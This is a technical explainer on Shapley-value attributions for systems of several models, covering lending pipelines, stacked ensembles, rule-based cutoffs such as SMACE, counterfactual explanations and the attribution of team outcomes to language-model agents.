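Suppose component $A$ outputs $x_1$, component $B$ outputs $x_1 + x_2$, and the last model computes $|A - B|$. Since $x_1$ changes both outputs equally, the system's output is always $|x_2|$. At (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the exact attributions are 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$.

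Before propagating attributions, the analyst computes Shapley values for $A$ and $B$ by running the last model on every combination of old and new component outputs.

| $A$ | $B$ | Output | Known features that produce this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Impossible |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | Impossible |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Both |

$A$ can be 1 only if $x_1$ is 1, and then $B$ is at least 1. The calculation nevertheless treats $A$ and $B$ as if each could change while the other stayed fixed, and it attributes 0 to $A$ and 1 to $B$. Because $x_1$ and $x_2$ each raised $B$ by 1, the rule then gives each of them ½, half of the total, even though one of them can never change the system's output.

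Wrapping the system avoids the error, because both components then receive the same value of $x_1$. The example also shows why the rule lacks *implementation invariance*, the property that two systems with the same output for every input get the same attributions. A single model that computed $|x_2|$ directly would get the correct attributions, 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues list implementation invariance among the properties their method doesn't guarantee.

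### The digit and home-loan experiments

These examples show that large errors can happen, but not how often they happen in trained models. Chen and colleagues tested the rule on a pipeline for images of handwritten digits and on the simulated lending system.

For the digits, the researchers trained a neural network to recognise all ten, removed its output layer, and used the 100 numbers from the layer before it as inputs to a boosted-tree model. The trees classified images as zero or not zero with 99.8% accuracy. The researchers explained five images at a time against 100 random baseline images. They then set the 10% of pixels with the largest positive attributions, or the largest negative ones, to the baseline average and measured how much the prediction changed. They repeated the test on 20 random sets of five images. G-DeepSHAP did better than KernelSHAP and LIME and about as well as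 order sampling, and it was roughly ten times faster than the fastest of those three methods.

The home-loan system uses 22 features of people who applied for a line of credit against their homes. The data record whether each person repaid within two years. The researchers gave three features to the "fraud" model, nine to the credit model, and ten to the bank model, which also received the scores from the other two models. The fraud and bank models were boosted trees, and the credit model was a neural network. All three learned to predict repayment, so the "fraud" model does not predict fraud.

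They explained 1,000 applicants against 100 baseline applicants, then tested the attributions by replacing each applicant's five most positive or five most negative features. G-DeepSHAP was competitive with the best methods, KernelSHAP and order sampling, and was several orders of magnitude faster than both. It did much better than LIME and was about ten times faster. In the bank model's own attributions, the two scores were among the most important inputs. After propagation, the age of the oldest account and the months since the last delinquency took their place.

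Chen and colleagues consider these features a sensible result, but it is odd that a low number of months since the last delinquency pushed the prediction towards repayment, since a recent missed payment is normally a bad sign. The cause may be how the data encode people who have never missed a payment. Whatever the cause, propagation would pass this odd attribution on to the applicant.

The lending experiment couldn't have exposed the problem with shared features, because the researchers gave each feature to only one model. The prediction task was also not demanding. The bank model's area under the ROC curve was 0.681, so it ranks a random good risk above a random bad one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A deletion test also can't detect errors in the sizes of the attributions.

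They also used the rule to attribute a mortality model's loss by treating the loss as one more function at the end of the series. G-DeepSHAP was about 100 times faster at this than the model-agnostic methods. Deleting features according to their negative loss attributions raised the loss more with G-DeepSHAP than with any other method tested, and its results for positive attributions were close to the best.

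Comparing the attributions with exact Shapley values would be more informative than any of these tests. This is feasible for the home-loan system, at least for a few applicants, because 22 features have only about 4.2 million subsets. For systems built only from neural networks, *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that can compute exact values with somewhat more features. The algorithm sorts the subsets into branches according to whether they include certain features, and computes upper and lower limits on a feature's contribution within each branch. It keeps splitting branches until the limits are close enough or meet. It found exact values for networks with up to 25 features, taking about five minutes per case for the largest. Plain enumeration ran out of memory beyond 20 features.

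Boetius and colleagues used these exact values to check several sampling methods. One method, which fits boosted trees, gave erratic results across data sets when the model was a neural network. This problem hadn't been apparent in earlier tests on tree models. That is a good reason to test the rescale rule on the kinds of models a company actually connects.

### Explaining a decision across companies

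The rule's main attraction for lenders is that nobody has to hand over a model. Chen and colleagues outline an exchange between the three companies. With the details it needs, it works like this:

1. The companies agree on a list of baseline applicants, and the fraud and credit companies score all of them as well as the refused applicant.
2. The bank explains its own model against each baseline applicant, which gives an attribution for each of its features and for the two scores.
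3. The bank sends the credit company the attributions of the credit score, one for each baseline applicant, and does the same with the fraud company.
4. Each company divides these by the changes in its score, multiplies them by its own attributions, averages over the baseline applicants and returns one number per feature.
5. The bank adds up the shares of any feature that appears more than once and reports the combined list.

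The researchers state that the companies must agree to work together and must use a consistent set of baselines. The companies need to match baseline applicants by identifier, as in the specification, because each company divides by the change in score from one particular baseline applicant.

The companies also have to be honest, because the bank can check very little of what it receives. The returned attributions must sum to what the bank sent, except where a score didn't change, but a company could move half of a controversial feature's share to a harmless one and still pass this check. The exchange can also reveal details of a company's model. If the credit model is linear and the bank knows an applicant's income and the baseline incomes, it can work out the coefficient for income by division.

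Chen and colleagues consider G-DeepSHAP best suited to debugging models and finding scientific leads to study further. For high-stakes decisions, they say it may be more appropriate to run a method with guaranteed properties to completion, or to use a model that people can interpret directly. They add that neither is feasible when the models belong to different companies, and they see G-DeepSHAP as a promising option there. But their main example is a home loan, which is a high-stakes decision, so their own warning applies to it.

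Exact attributions may be more practical across companies than the paper suggests. For a given applicant and baseline applicant, a component's output depends only on which of its own features take the applicant's values and which take the baseline's. The fraud model has three features, so it needs to score 8 mixtures of the two people. The credit model has nine, so it needs to score 512. If the companies sent the bank these 520 scores for each of 100 baseline applicants, or 52,000 in total, the bank could look up every score it needed and compute the Shapley values for the whole system, either exactly or by sampling feature orders. The companies would not have to share their models, though they would reveal more about them than with the rescale rule. For a component with 30 features, a full table would be too large, but the company could score only the mixtures that arise in an agreed sample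 of orders.

### Stacked ensembles

A bank model that combines other models' scores resembles a *stacked ensemble*, in which several base models predict the same outcome and a final model learns to combine their predictions. Explaining only the final model attributes its output to the base models rather than to the original features. A doctor, for example, can't use the information that network 4 lowered a patient's predicted risk.

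Chen and colleagues tried three ways of combining five neural networks into an ensemble that predicts mortality. A plain average was more accurate than any single network, a logistic regression was more accurate still, and boosted trees were the most accurate. The logistic regression relied mainly on the two most accurate networks. Surprisingly, high predictions from one of those two networks lowered the boosted trees' output.

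That negative effect may be real, or it may come from how the analyst computed it. All five networks use the same patient data, so their predictions will tend to rise and fall together. Marginal attributions for the final model pair one network's prediction for the patient with other networks' predictions for somebody else, and many of those combinations would rarely occur. Because every feature in a stacked model feeds several components, stacking is where the rescale rule most needs checking against a wrapped explanation. The average avoids the problem because it is linear, and so does the logistic regression if the analyst explains its log-odds. The researchers report only that the propagated attributions in this ensemble look reasonable.

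Some studies explain both levels of models without connecting the explanations. Nikolaidis, Sachpekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Explainable Bicuspid Aortic Valve Diagnosis Using Stacked Ensembles on Echocardiography*, used heart ultrasound videos from 90 patients at one clinic to detect aortic valves that have two flaps instead of the usual three. Of these patients, 48 had the two-flap valve. Five video networks each produced a probability for each type of valve. Five final models took these ten probabilities as inputs, and the researchers averaged and recalibrated the final models' outputs. The system found 88% of the two-flap valves, and 94% of the valves it classified as two-flap did have two flaps.

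For the networks, the researchers used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the image regions that support a prediction. The maps concentrated on the valve and the base of the aorta, except in misclassified cases, where they were diffuse or in the wrong place. For the final stage, the researchers computed SHAP values for the ten probabilities and averaged their sizes across patients. To help find faults, a cardiologist can see which regions supported a network's prediction and how much the ensemble depended on that network on average. But the report doesn't show how much a region of the image contributed to the final diagnosis. Applying the rescale rule to the heat maps wouldn't give this contribution, because Grad-CAM's values don't sum to the change in a network's output.

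One of the study's conclusions from the SHAP values is also too strong. Because the three-flap probabilities of three networks had the largest values, Nikolaidis and colleagues infer that the ensemble works mainly by discounting strong evidence for a normal valve. But each network's two probabilities sum to 1, so strong evidence for one type is always weak evidence for the other. SHAP computed the split between them partly from impossible inputs, such as 0.9 for both types. An attribution is meaningful here only if it treats a network's two probabilities as a single feature.

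### Giving the final model attributions as inputs

*XStacking* (Garouani, Barhrhouj and Teste, 2025) changes the ensemble instead of explaining it afterwards. It computes each base model's Shapley values for every case and trains the final model on those values in place of the predictions. With three base models and ten features, the final model has 30 inputs, such as "the Shapley value of income in the decision tree". This loses little information, because a base model's Shapley values sum to its prediction minus a constant (the efficiency property).

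They tested the design on 29 data sets, with decision trees, linear models and neural networks as base models. When the final model was a support vector machine, XStacking was at least as accurate as ordinary stacking on 16 of 17 classification tasks and better on 11 of 12 regression tasks. With boosted trees as the final model, it was at least as accurate on 14 of 17 classification tasks. Part of the gain may come from giving the final model more detailed inputs than a handful of predictions. However, the system has to compute Shapley values for every prediction, even when nobody asks for an explanation.

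Garouani and colleagues call the resulting system inherently explainable, but their evidence is qualitative and shows only that the important features match what experts would expect. The final model's inputs are named after features, which is an improvement on "network 4". However, the Shapley value of a feature in a base model also depends on the other features. Suppose the base model computes $x_1x_2$ and the baseline is (0, 0). The Shapley value of $x_1$ is then $x_1x_2/2$, which is 3 at (2, 3). If the final model outputs this number, an explanation of the final model alone attributes all 3 to the input named after $x_1$. But the system's output is $x_1x_2/2$, so the exact attributions are 1.5 to each feature. XStacking therefore needs propagation or wrapping as much as an ordinary stacked ensemble does.

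### Attributing the output to connections

*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) gives attributions to the connections between parts of a system instead of to its features. It represents the system as a graph, with the original features at one end and the final output at the other. Every connection starts at its baseline value. The analyst then takes the features in a random order and follows each one's connections through to the output, also in a random order, updating values along the way. Whenever the output changes, the method credits that change to every connection on the path just followed. A connection's attribution is its average credit over all such orders.

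Shapley Flow gives the exact answers on the examples where the rescale rule fails. For the cutoff at 3, it gives ½ to each feature, and for $\max(s, 0)$ it gives +½ and −½. For $|A - B|$ it gives the following.

| Connection | Attribution |
|---|---|
| $x_1$ to $A$ | −½ |
| $x_1$ to $B$ | +½ |
| $x_2$ to $B$ | 1 |
| $A$ to output | −½ |
| $B$ to output | 1½ |

The attributions on the connections leaving $x_1$ sum to 0 and the attribution on the one leaving $x_2$ is 1, as they should be. The attributions entering each component equal those leaving it, so a reader can follow an effect from a feature to the output. The calculation still passes through impossible combinations because it updates $A$ and $B$ one at a time. But it finishes with $x_1$ before updating $x_2$, so these steps cancel in the total for $x_1$ and affect only how that total divides between the two components.

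Wang and colleagues prove that their method is the only one with efficiency, linearity, zero credit for connections that have no effect, and boundary consistency. Boundary consistency means that a connection keeps its attribution wherever the analyst draws the line between the model and its inputs. In the loan system, the attributions of the connections into the bank model would stay the same whether the analyst opened up the credit model or treated it as a closed box. The rescale rule doesn't have this property in general.

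They designed the method for causal relationships in the world, where one feature influences another before either reaches the model. Using health data on 9,932 people, they explained a survival model's output for a 40-year-old relative to a 35-year-old. The marginal attribution of age was 0.10, but it rose to 0.16 when they included age's effect through other features such as blood pressure. This use requires a causal graph, and they admit that theirs was oversimplified. A system of models doesn't need a causal graph if the question is only what the models do with their inputs, because the engineers who built the system already know where each output goes.

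The drawback is that the analyst has to run every component on mixed inputs, as with wrapping, and Wang and colleagues sampled 10,000 orderings for each explanation. A team that owns all its models can realistically do this for individual decisions and will learn which component each effect passed through. Separate companies would first have to agree to run their models on mixed inputs for one another.

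## Rules and cutoffs applied to model outputs

The loan system ends with one cutoff, and the rescale rule handles even that badly. Many business systems end with a rule that combines several cutoffs, such as a minimum credit score, a maximum debt and a minimum age. People can read a business rule, so an analyst doesn't have to treat it as a black box. SMACE, a method by Lopardo and colleagues, uses the rule's conditions directly and needs only to run the models.

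### Why rules are hard to explain

A rule's output is constant almost everywhere and jumps at the cutoffs. If an applicant is far from every cutoff, small changes to her features don't change the decision, so gradients and other local methods give every feature zero. If she fails two conditions, correcting only one doesn't change the decision, so leave-one-out replacement gives both features zero, as it did in the "A or B" example.

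Lopardo and colleagues use a small example with no models, in which a rule approves a case if $x_1 \le 0.5$, $x_2 \ge 0.6$ and $x_3 \ge 0.2$. Each feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The case to be explained is (0.6, 0.1, 0.4), which fails the first two conditions. A random case meets the three conditions with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8, so the value function takes only three values.

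| Known features | Probability of approval |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16 |
| Only $x_3$ | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 |
| Any set with $x_1$ or $x_2$ | 0 |

In a third of all orders, $x_1$ comes first and lowers the probability by 0.16. In a sixth, it comes second, after $x_3$, and lowers the probability by 0.20. In the rest, $x_2$ has already reduced the probability to 0, so $x_1$ has no effect. The Shapley value of $x_1$ is therefore −0.16/3 − 0.20/6, or about −0.087, and $x_2$ has the same value. The Shapley value of $x_3$ is 0.04/3, or about 0.013, because it changes the probability only when it comes first, raising it by 0.04.

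The two failed conditions get equal attributions even though $x_1$ misses its cutoff by 0.1 and $x_2$ by 0.5. Lopardo and colleagues found the same tie in the default SHAP software (−0.08 for each) and in LIME (−0.21 for each), and they blame sampling too far from the boundary. This can't be the whole explanation for SHAP, because the exact calculation involves no sampling. Knowing either feature's value rules out approval, so the two features have identical effects on the value function and must receive equal Shapley values.

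The small positive value for $x_3$ is another case of credit for an irrelevant feature, since $x_1$ alone guarantees the refusal. To avoid this, *Shapley Revisited* (2025) suggests measures based on the minimal sets of facts that guarantee an output. Here those sets are $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2\}$, so $x_3$ would get zero credit.

### How SMACE works

Lopardo and colleagues start from two properties they want an explanation to have. A feature's contribution should be positive if it meets its condition and negative if it doesn't, and the contribution should be larger the closer the feature is to its cutoff. The method has five steps:

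1. Explain each model's output for the case, with KernelSHAP or any other measure of feature importance.
2. Take the absolute values of each model's attributions and divide them by their sum, so that they become shares that add up to 1.
3. Rescale every feature and component output so that its values in the training data run from 0 to 1.
4. For each condition, find the distance $d$ between the rescaled value and the cutoff. The condition scores $1-d$ if the case meets it and $d-1$ if it doesn't.
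5. Give each feature the score of its own condition, if it has one, plus its share of the score of every condition on a model's output.

In symbols, the total for feature $j$ is

$$e_j = r_j + \sum_m r_m\,\hat\phi_j^{(m)}$$

where $r_j$ is the score of the feature's own condition, $r_m$ is the score of the condition on model $m$, and $\hat\phi_j^{(m)}$ is the feature's share of that model. The shares put models with different units on the same footing. Without them, a model that predicts a customer's value in thousands of euros would swamp one that predicts a probability.

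The method assumes that conditions involve numbers, not categories. It also assumes that each condition concerns a single feature or component output, which excludes rules such as "debt below income", and that no models run in series, which excludes the loan system.

With no models in the three-condition example, only the fourth step matters.

| Condition | Value | Exact Shapley value | SMACE |
|---|---|---|---|
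| $x_1 \le 0.5$ | 0.6 | −0.087 | −0.9 |
| $x_2 \ge 0.6$ | 0.1 | −0.087 | −0.5 |
| $x_3 \ge 0.2$ | 0.4 | +0.013 | +0.8 |

SMACE breaks the tie in favour of $x_1$, which is closer to its cutoff. Its scores don't satisfy efficiency and are easy to misread as parts of a total. For example, the case at (0.51, 0.6, 0.2) just fails the first condition and exactly meets the other two. SMACE gives −0.99, 1 and 1, which sum to +1.01 even though the case is refused, and the feature that caused the refusal has the smallest score in absolute terms. The exact Shapley values are −0.32, 0.13 and 0.03, which correctly sum to −0.16, and the failed condition has the largest absolute value.

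### What absolute values lose

The second example from Lopardo and colleagues adds two linear models, $m_1 = x_2 + 2x_3$ and $m_2 = 700x_1 - 500x_2 + 1000x_3$. The rule now requires $x_1 \le 0.5$, $x_2 \ge 0.6$, $m_1 \ge 1$ and $m_2 \le 600$. At (0.6, 0.1, 0.4) the models output 0.9 and 770, so the case fails all four conditions.

Only the final totals are published, but the steps are easy to reconstruct approximately. The figures below assume that every feature has a mean of 0.5, that $m_1$ ranges from 0 to 3, and that $m_2$ ranges from −500 to 1,700. The rescaled distances to the two models' cutoffs are 0.1/3 and 170/2,200, which give scores of −0.97 and −0.92. For a linear model, each feature's attribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean.

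| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution in $m_1$ | 0 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Share of $m_1$ | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Attribution in $m_2$ | +70 | +200 | −100 |
| Share of $m_2$ | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Score of own condition | −0.90 | −0.50 | None |
| Score through $m_1$ | 0 | −0.64 | −0.32 |
| Score through $m_2$ | −0.17 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Reconstructed total | −1.07 | −1.64 | −0.57 |
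| Published total | −1.03 | −1.73 | −0.54 |

The totals differ slightly, probably because the published ones come from a random sample of 1,000 cases.

The reconstruction shows a problem that the paper doesn't discuss. Compared with its average, $x_3$ lowers $m_2$ by 100, which brings $m_2$ closer to the limit of 600. But the second step discards the minus sign, so $x_3$ gets 27% of the blame for exceeding that limit. If the shares kept their signs, the −0.25 would become +0.25 and the total for $x_3$ would be about −0.07 instead of −0.57.

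An exact calculation supports SHAP's value of +0.02 for $x_3$, although Lopardo and colleagues regard the negative total as correct and criticize SHAP for its positive value. About 14% of random cases meet all four conditions, compared with 20% of random cases with $x_3 = 0.4$. Having $x_3 = 0.4$ therefore makes approval more likely, and dividing the increase by 3, as before, gives about +0.02.

They also say that the decision cannot change until every feature with a negative contribution moves. Their own example contradicts this. If $x_1$ falls to 0.5 and $x_2$ rises to 0.6, the models output 1.4 and 450, and the case meets all four conditions with $x_3$ unchanged. They mistakenly treat the conditions as independent, but changing two features can also correct both models' outputs.

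### Tests on three data sets

Lopardo and colleagues also compared SMACE with SHAP and LIME on three simulated decisions. For each decision, they took 100 cases that failed the rule and used each method to find the features with negative contributions. They then varied those features at random around their original values, 1,000 times per case, and counted how often the result met the rule.

| Decision | Models | Result |
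|---|---|---|
| Cancer treatment | One, predicting malignancy | SMACE better than SHAP and LIME throughout |
| Blocking fraudulent payments | One, predicting fraud | SMACE and SHAP level |
| Offer to keep a phone customer | Two, predicting departure and customer value | Error bars of all three methods overlap |

In the fraud example, five of the six conditions apply directly to features, and the model has little influence. SMACE and SHAP find much the same negative features, as they did in the three-condition example. The researchers attribute SMACE's weaker result on the phone data to the many categories in that data. The phone test is also the only one with more than one model, so there is little evidence that SMACE combines models well.

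The choice of cases may have favoured SMACE. The main text describes the 100 cases as random, but according to the supplement they were those closest to the boundary, and the researchers varied the negative features one by one, in order of importance. Small random changes are more likely to push a feature across a nearby cutoff than a distant one, and SMACE ranks features near their cutoffs first.

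### Is nearness part of the explanation?

The argument for SMACE is that SHAP omits something an applicant would want to know if it gives the same attribution to a near miss and a hopeless failure. This argument is reasonable for a loan officer deciding which files deserve a second look, since an applicant only slightly over the debt limit may be able to pay off some debt this month.

SHAP measures how much each feature contributes to the difference between this decision and the average decision, and both failures contribute equally. It was never meant to measure how close a feature is to its cutoff. Lopardo and colleagues assume from the start that closer features should have larger contributions, then fault SHAP for lacking this property, so their comparison doesn't show that SHAP measures those contributions badly.

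The assumption also has odd results. Suppose the applicant's debt is the highest in the training data and the limit is close to the lowest. The rescaled distance is nearly 1, so SMACE gives the worst possible failure a score of almost 0. A bank that used these scores to choose the main reason for a refusal would report the conditions the applicant narrowly failed and leave out the debt limit.

The scores also depend on outliers. If incomes in the training data run from 0 to 200,000 and an applicant is 10,000 short of the minimum, the distance is 0.05 and the score is −0.95. Adding one person with an income of 10 million to the data changes the score to −0.999, although the applicant and the rule are the same.

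Even someone who wants advice needs to know more than the distance to the cutoff. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) argues that crossing a nearby boundary may lead to a region with few real examples of the desired outcome. A two-year shortfall in credit history may also look small after rescaling, even though the applicant can't make it up quickly.

### Explaining the margin

An alternative is to explain the *margin*, the signed distance between a component's output and its cutoff, in the output's original units. This works neatly for $m_2$ in the two-model example because its output for the average case is exactly 600, the same as the cutoff. The attributions of +70, +200 and −100 therefore add up to the 170 by which the case exceeds the limit, and their signs show directly that $x_3$ helped.

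The average case usually isn't at the cutoff, so the analyst has to choose baseline cases that are. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) uses altered versions of the explained case that would get the other decision. The closer their outputs are to the cutoff, the closer the sum of the attributions is to the margin. In lending, the baseline can instead be real applicants who only just passed. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) applies Shapley values with a fixed baseline to declined credit applications.

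But applicants can pass narrowly for different reasons. In the loan example, the refused applicant's output is 0.45, while someone with only the missed payment would pass with 0.54 and someone with only the short history would pass with 0.61. Comparing her with the first attributes the whole difference of −0.09 to her short history, while comparing her with the second attributes the whole −0.16 to her missed payment.

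Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how often the choice of comparison applicants changes the main reason given for a declined application. They simulated credit records, trained boosted trees to predict default, and declined the riskiest 20% of applicants. They then explained each declined applicant's score against 50 applicants who had narrowly passed, chosen either at random or because the trees treated their records most similarly to the declined applicant's. Switching between the two methods changed the main reason for 32% of declined applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true default odds, known from the simulation, changed it for only about 7%.

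One applicant had a recent account more than 90 days past due and was using 53% of her revolving credit limit. The attributions are in log-odds of default, so positive values raise her predicted risk.

| | Random narrow passes | Similar narrow passes |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of revolving limit in use | 53% | 27% |
| Applicants with a past-due account | 54% | 100% |
| Attribution to past-due accounts | +1.87 | +0.61 |
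| Attribution to revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Total gap, all features | 1.76 | 1.75 |

Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large. The totals are almost identical but the main reasons differ, so the totals can't settle the matter. Sudjianto and Burakov treat the choice of comparison group as a policy decision for the lender, so the lender should make it once, in the specification, and not after seeing which reason each group produces.

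Explaining the margin also has a general weakness of explaining scores, which is that a feature can contribute heavily to the score without affecting the decision. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) gives the example of a score $A_1 + A_2 + 10A_1A_3 + 10A_2A_3$ with a cutoff of 1. When all three features are 1 and the baseline is all zeros, the score is 22 and the Shapley values are 6, 6 and 10, so $A_3$ appears most important. But $A_3$ can never change the decision, because it adds to the score only if $A_1$ or $A_2$ is 1, and either of those already brings the score up to the cutoff.

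### Listing the failed conditions

The simplest way to explain a rule's result is to list the conditions that the case failed. In the two-model example, $x_1$ was 0.6 but had to be at most 0.5, $x_2$ was 0.1 but had to be at least 0.6, $m_1$ was 0.9 but had to be at least 1, and $m_2$ was 770 but had to be at most 600. Each statement is exact, needs no baseline and shows how far the value was from its limit.

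Lopardo and colleagues object that a bare list of conditions doesn't show which are close to changing, and that a long list is hard to read. Printing each value beside its cutoff meets the first objection. The second is fair, but most written policies have fewer conditions than a credit model has features. A more serious problem is that the applicant learns nothing from "$m_2$ was 770" about the features behind it. The analyst can fix this by attributing each failed component output to the original features, with signs, in that component's own units. The analyst doesn't need to add these attributions across conditions, and so doesn't need to turn them into unsigned shares.

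Rules can also take priority over one another. *AI Assisted Workflow Optimization and Automation* (2026) describes a design that applies legal constraints first, then internal policy, then the model's score, so a legal rejection overrides the score. If an applicant is rejected for being under the legal age, the attributions for her credit score don't explain the decision. The system records which rule applied, its version number and the evidence for it, which is enough to identify such cases.

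### Whether one repair is enough

Attributions for a decision don't show what has to change, though a list of failed conditions usually does. Under the three-condition rule, the baseline (0.4, 0.7, 0.3) passes. Whichever failing feature comes first lowers the decision from 1 to 0, so $x_1$ and $x_2$ get −½ each. The missed payment and short history in the loan example also get −½ each. But the loan applicant would pass if either problem were removed, while the case under the three-condition rule would pass only if both features were fixed.

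Fernández-Loría and colleagues found the same thing in data from Lending Club, using a simulated lender that refused anyone whose predicted default risk was above 23%. For one refused applicant, they considered only the loan amount and annual income. Changing either to its average value would have reversed the decision, and each had an attribution of 0.5. When they lowered the cutoff by 2.5 percentage points, the applicant needed both changes to be approved, but each attribution was still 0.5.

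Other measures do distinguish the two situations. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) tests whether a feature's value is necessary for a decision by changing that feature alone, and whether it is sufficient by holding it fixed and changing everything else. *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning* (2020) describes the RESP score, which is 1 for a feature that can reverse the decision alone and ½ for one that can reverse it only if one other feature also changes.

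| For each of the two problem features | Loan refusal | Three-condition rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution for the decision | −½ | −½ |
| Necessary for the refusal? | Yes | No |
| Sufficient for the refusal? | No | Yes |
| RESP score | 1 | ½ |

Here a high RESP score means that one repair is enough. It doesn't measure how large the repair must be, although a later version in *Attribution-Scores in Data Management and Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) also accounts for how many of a feature's possible values would reverse the decision.

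Fernández-Loría and colleagues prefer to report the repairs themselves. They define a *counterfactual explanation* as a set of features that reverses the decision when the analyst replaces their values, and that would not do so if any feature were left out. The loan refusal has two such explanations, one for each problem. The three-condition refusal has one, containing both features.

Because the method needs only the final decision, it works on systems with several models. The researchers tested it on a charity's mailing list, with one model predicting whether a household would donate and another predicting how much. The system multiplied the two predictions, and the charity wrote to the 5% of households with the highest results. For one household, the average size of past gifts had a negative SHAP value in the model of the amount, but it appeared in all six counterfactual explanations of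 why the charity wrote. SHAP had averaged the feature's effects over many combinations of features, including combinations that didn't matter for this decision.

Counterfactual explanations depend on the replacement values at least as much as attributions depend on the baseline. With average values as replacements, the three-condition rule has no explanation, because the average $x_2$ is 0.5 and the rule requires 0.6. In the Lending Club study, average values made the loan amount a sufficient reason for some refusals. When the study instead used values typical of similar approved applicants, the loan amount no longer appeared and income became the main reason.

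There may also be too many explanations to report, as with one Lending Club applicant who had 15. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) shows that summarizing them by how often each feature appears can't distinguish features that are necessary for the change from those that merely changed along with them. Shapley values computed against the same counterfactual cases can distinguish them, so the two approaches work better together than the examples used to support either one suggest.

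### Methods since SMACE

SMACE appears to have no direct successor. Lopardo and colleagues planned to allow categories in the rules by replacing each category with a number. They also planned to extend SMACE to models in series by weighting each model's importance by its contribution to the next. Unless those contributions kept their signs, each additional model would add another chance of blaming a feature that had helped.

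Other researchers have built nearness to the cutoff into attributions for a single model. CounterShapley, a method in *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (2023), gives more importance to features that offer a short path to the other decision. In simple two-feature tests, its values often differed considerably from those of SHAP and LIME, as expected, since it measures something different.

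Recent work on systems that combine models with rules emphasizes good record-keeping more than new attribution formulas. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) gives the example of a payment that scores 0.72 for fraud risk and goes through because the threshold for review is 0.75. One team typically owns the model and another owns the threshold, and neither may understand how the two interact. The proposed remedy is to record the handoff between model and threshold. For the loan system, that means storing the score, the cutoff used and the version of each, because an analyst who has only the word "refused" can't later work out how far the score was from the cutoff or which conditions failed.

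## Attributing the outcome to components, including language-model agents

A bank that buys scores from two companies may want to know how much each score contributes to its decisions, regardless of the features behind it. A developer whose team of language-model agents keeps failing a task may want to know how much each agent contributes to the failure. In both cases the analyst attributes the outcome to components, just as an analyst who explains only the last stage of a stacked ensemble attributes its output to the base models. The Shapley formula still applies, with components in place of features, but the analyst has to decide what removing a component means.

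### What replaces a missing component

Suppose the bank wants to measure the contribution of the credit model. If it deletes the credit score without replacing it, the bank model can't run. If it substitutes a default, such as the average score, it measures how much this applicant's score matters. If it buys a score from another company, it measures what it would lose by changing supplier, which may be almost nothing even if the bank could not lend without a credit score.

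The bank also has to choose which combinations of components to run. With six components, leave-one-out takes seven runs per case, while exact Shapley values take 64. The bank must also choose which outcome to attribute, which might be one applicant's estimate, the accuracy of a year's decisions, or the cost of running the system.

*Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets out these three choices for teams of agents. An agent here is a language model that has a role, instructions and tools, and exchanges messages with other agents. Some teams have a coordinator, which divides up the task, instructs the workers and writes the final answer, but can't use the tools needed for the work. Removing the coordinator can stop the whole team, and analysts commonly give a score of 0 to any combination of agents that can't run.

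That 0 has a large effect on the attributions. Suppose a coordinator manages workers A and B. The team succeeds on 60% of tasks with both workers, 50% with only A, 40% with only B, and 0% with neither. Suppose also that a short script, which sends the task to every worker and picks an answer by a fixed rule, would achieve the same success rates as the coordinator.

| What replaces the coordinator | Coordinator | Worker A | Worker B | Total |
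|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so the team scores 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| The script | 0 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

If nothing replaces the coordinator, it gets more than half of the credit, because neither worker can add anything without it. Lu and colleagues warn that this mixes up an agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system running. If the script replaces the coordinator, the coordinator gets no credit, because it does no better than the script. Both rows are correct, but someone planning for outages needs the top row, and someone deciding whether to pay for a better coordinator needs the bottom one.

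### Four ways to intervene on an agent

Lu and colleagues measured how much these choices matter on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft | Craft items in a game based on Minecraft | Five, with different tools |
| WorkBench | Office tasks involving calendars, email and customer records | Five, two of them identical |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Answer research questions from about 100,000 documents | Four, with the same tools |
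| LiveCodeBench | Solve competitive programming problems | Four, only one of which can write code |

Each team was arranged in four layouts. In the independent layout, workers don't communicate. In the decentralised layout, they share findings with one another. In the centralised layout, they communicate only through a coordinator. The hybrid layout has both a coordinator and direct links between workers.

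The researchers then intervened on the agents in four ways: removing an agent, having a language model predict the result of removing it, replacing the model behind it, or giving it an automatically improved prompt. The agents normally ran on GPT-5.4. The replacement model was GPT-OSS-120B, and the agent kept the same role, instructions and tools. The researchers estimated the attributions from 100 tasks per benchmark, with three runs of each configuration.

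Removing the coordinator had the largest effect of any removal. It cut the success rate by 16 to 34 percentage points in every centralised and hybrid team, averaged over combinations as in the Shapley formula. Replacing the coordinator's model generally changed the rate by between −4 and +3 points, which suggests that the teams needed a coordinator but not that particular model.

To measure how concentrated the attributions were, Lu and colleagues used normalised entropy,

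$$H = -\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i$$

where $n$ is the number of agents and $p_i$ is agent $i$'s share of the total when all attributions count as positive. It is 0 if one agent has all the attribution and 1 if every agent has the same amount. In the centralised layout, the Shapley values gave these results:

| Benchmark | Removal | Model replacement |
|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft | 0.580 | 0.929 |
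| WorkBench | 0.739 | 0.933 |
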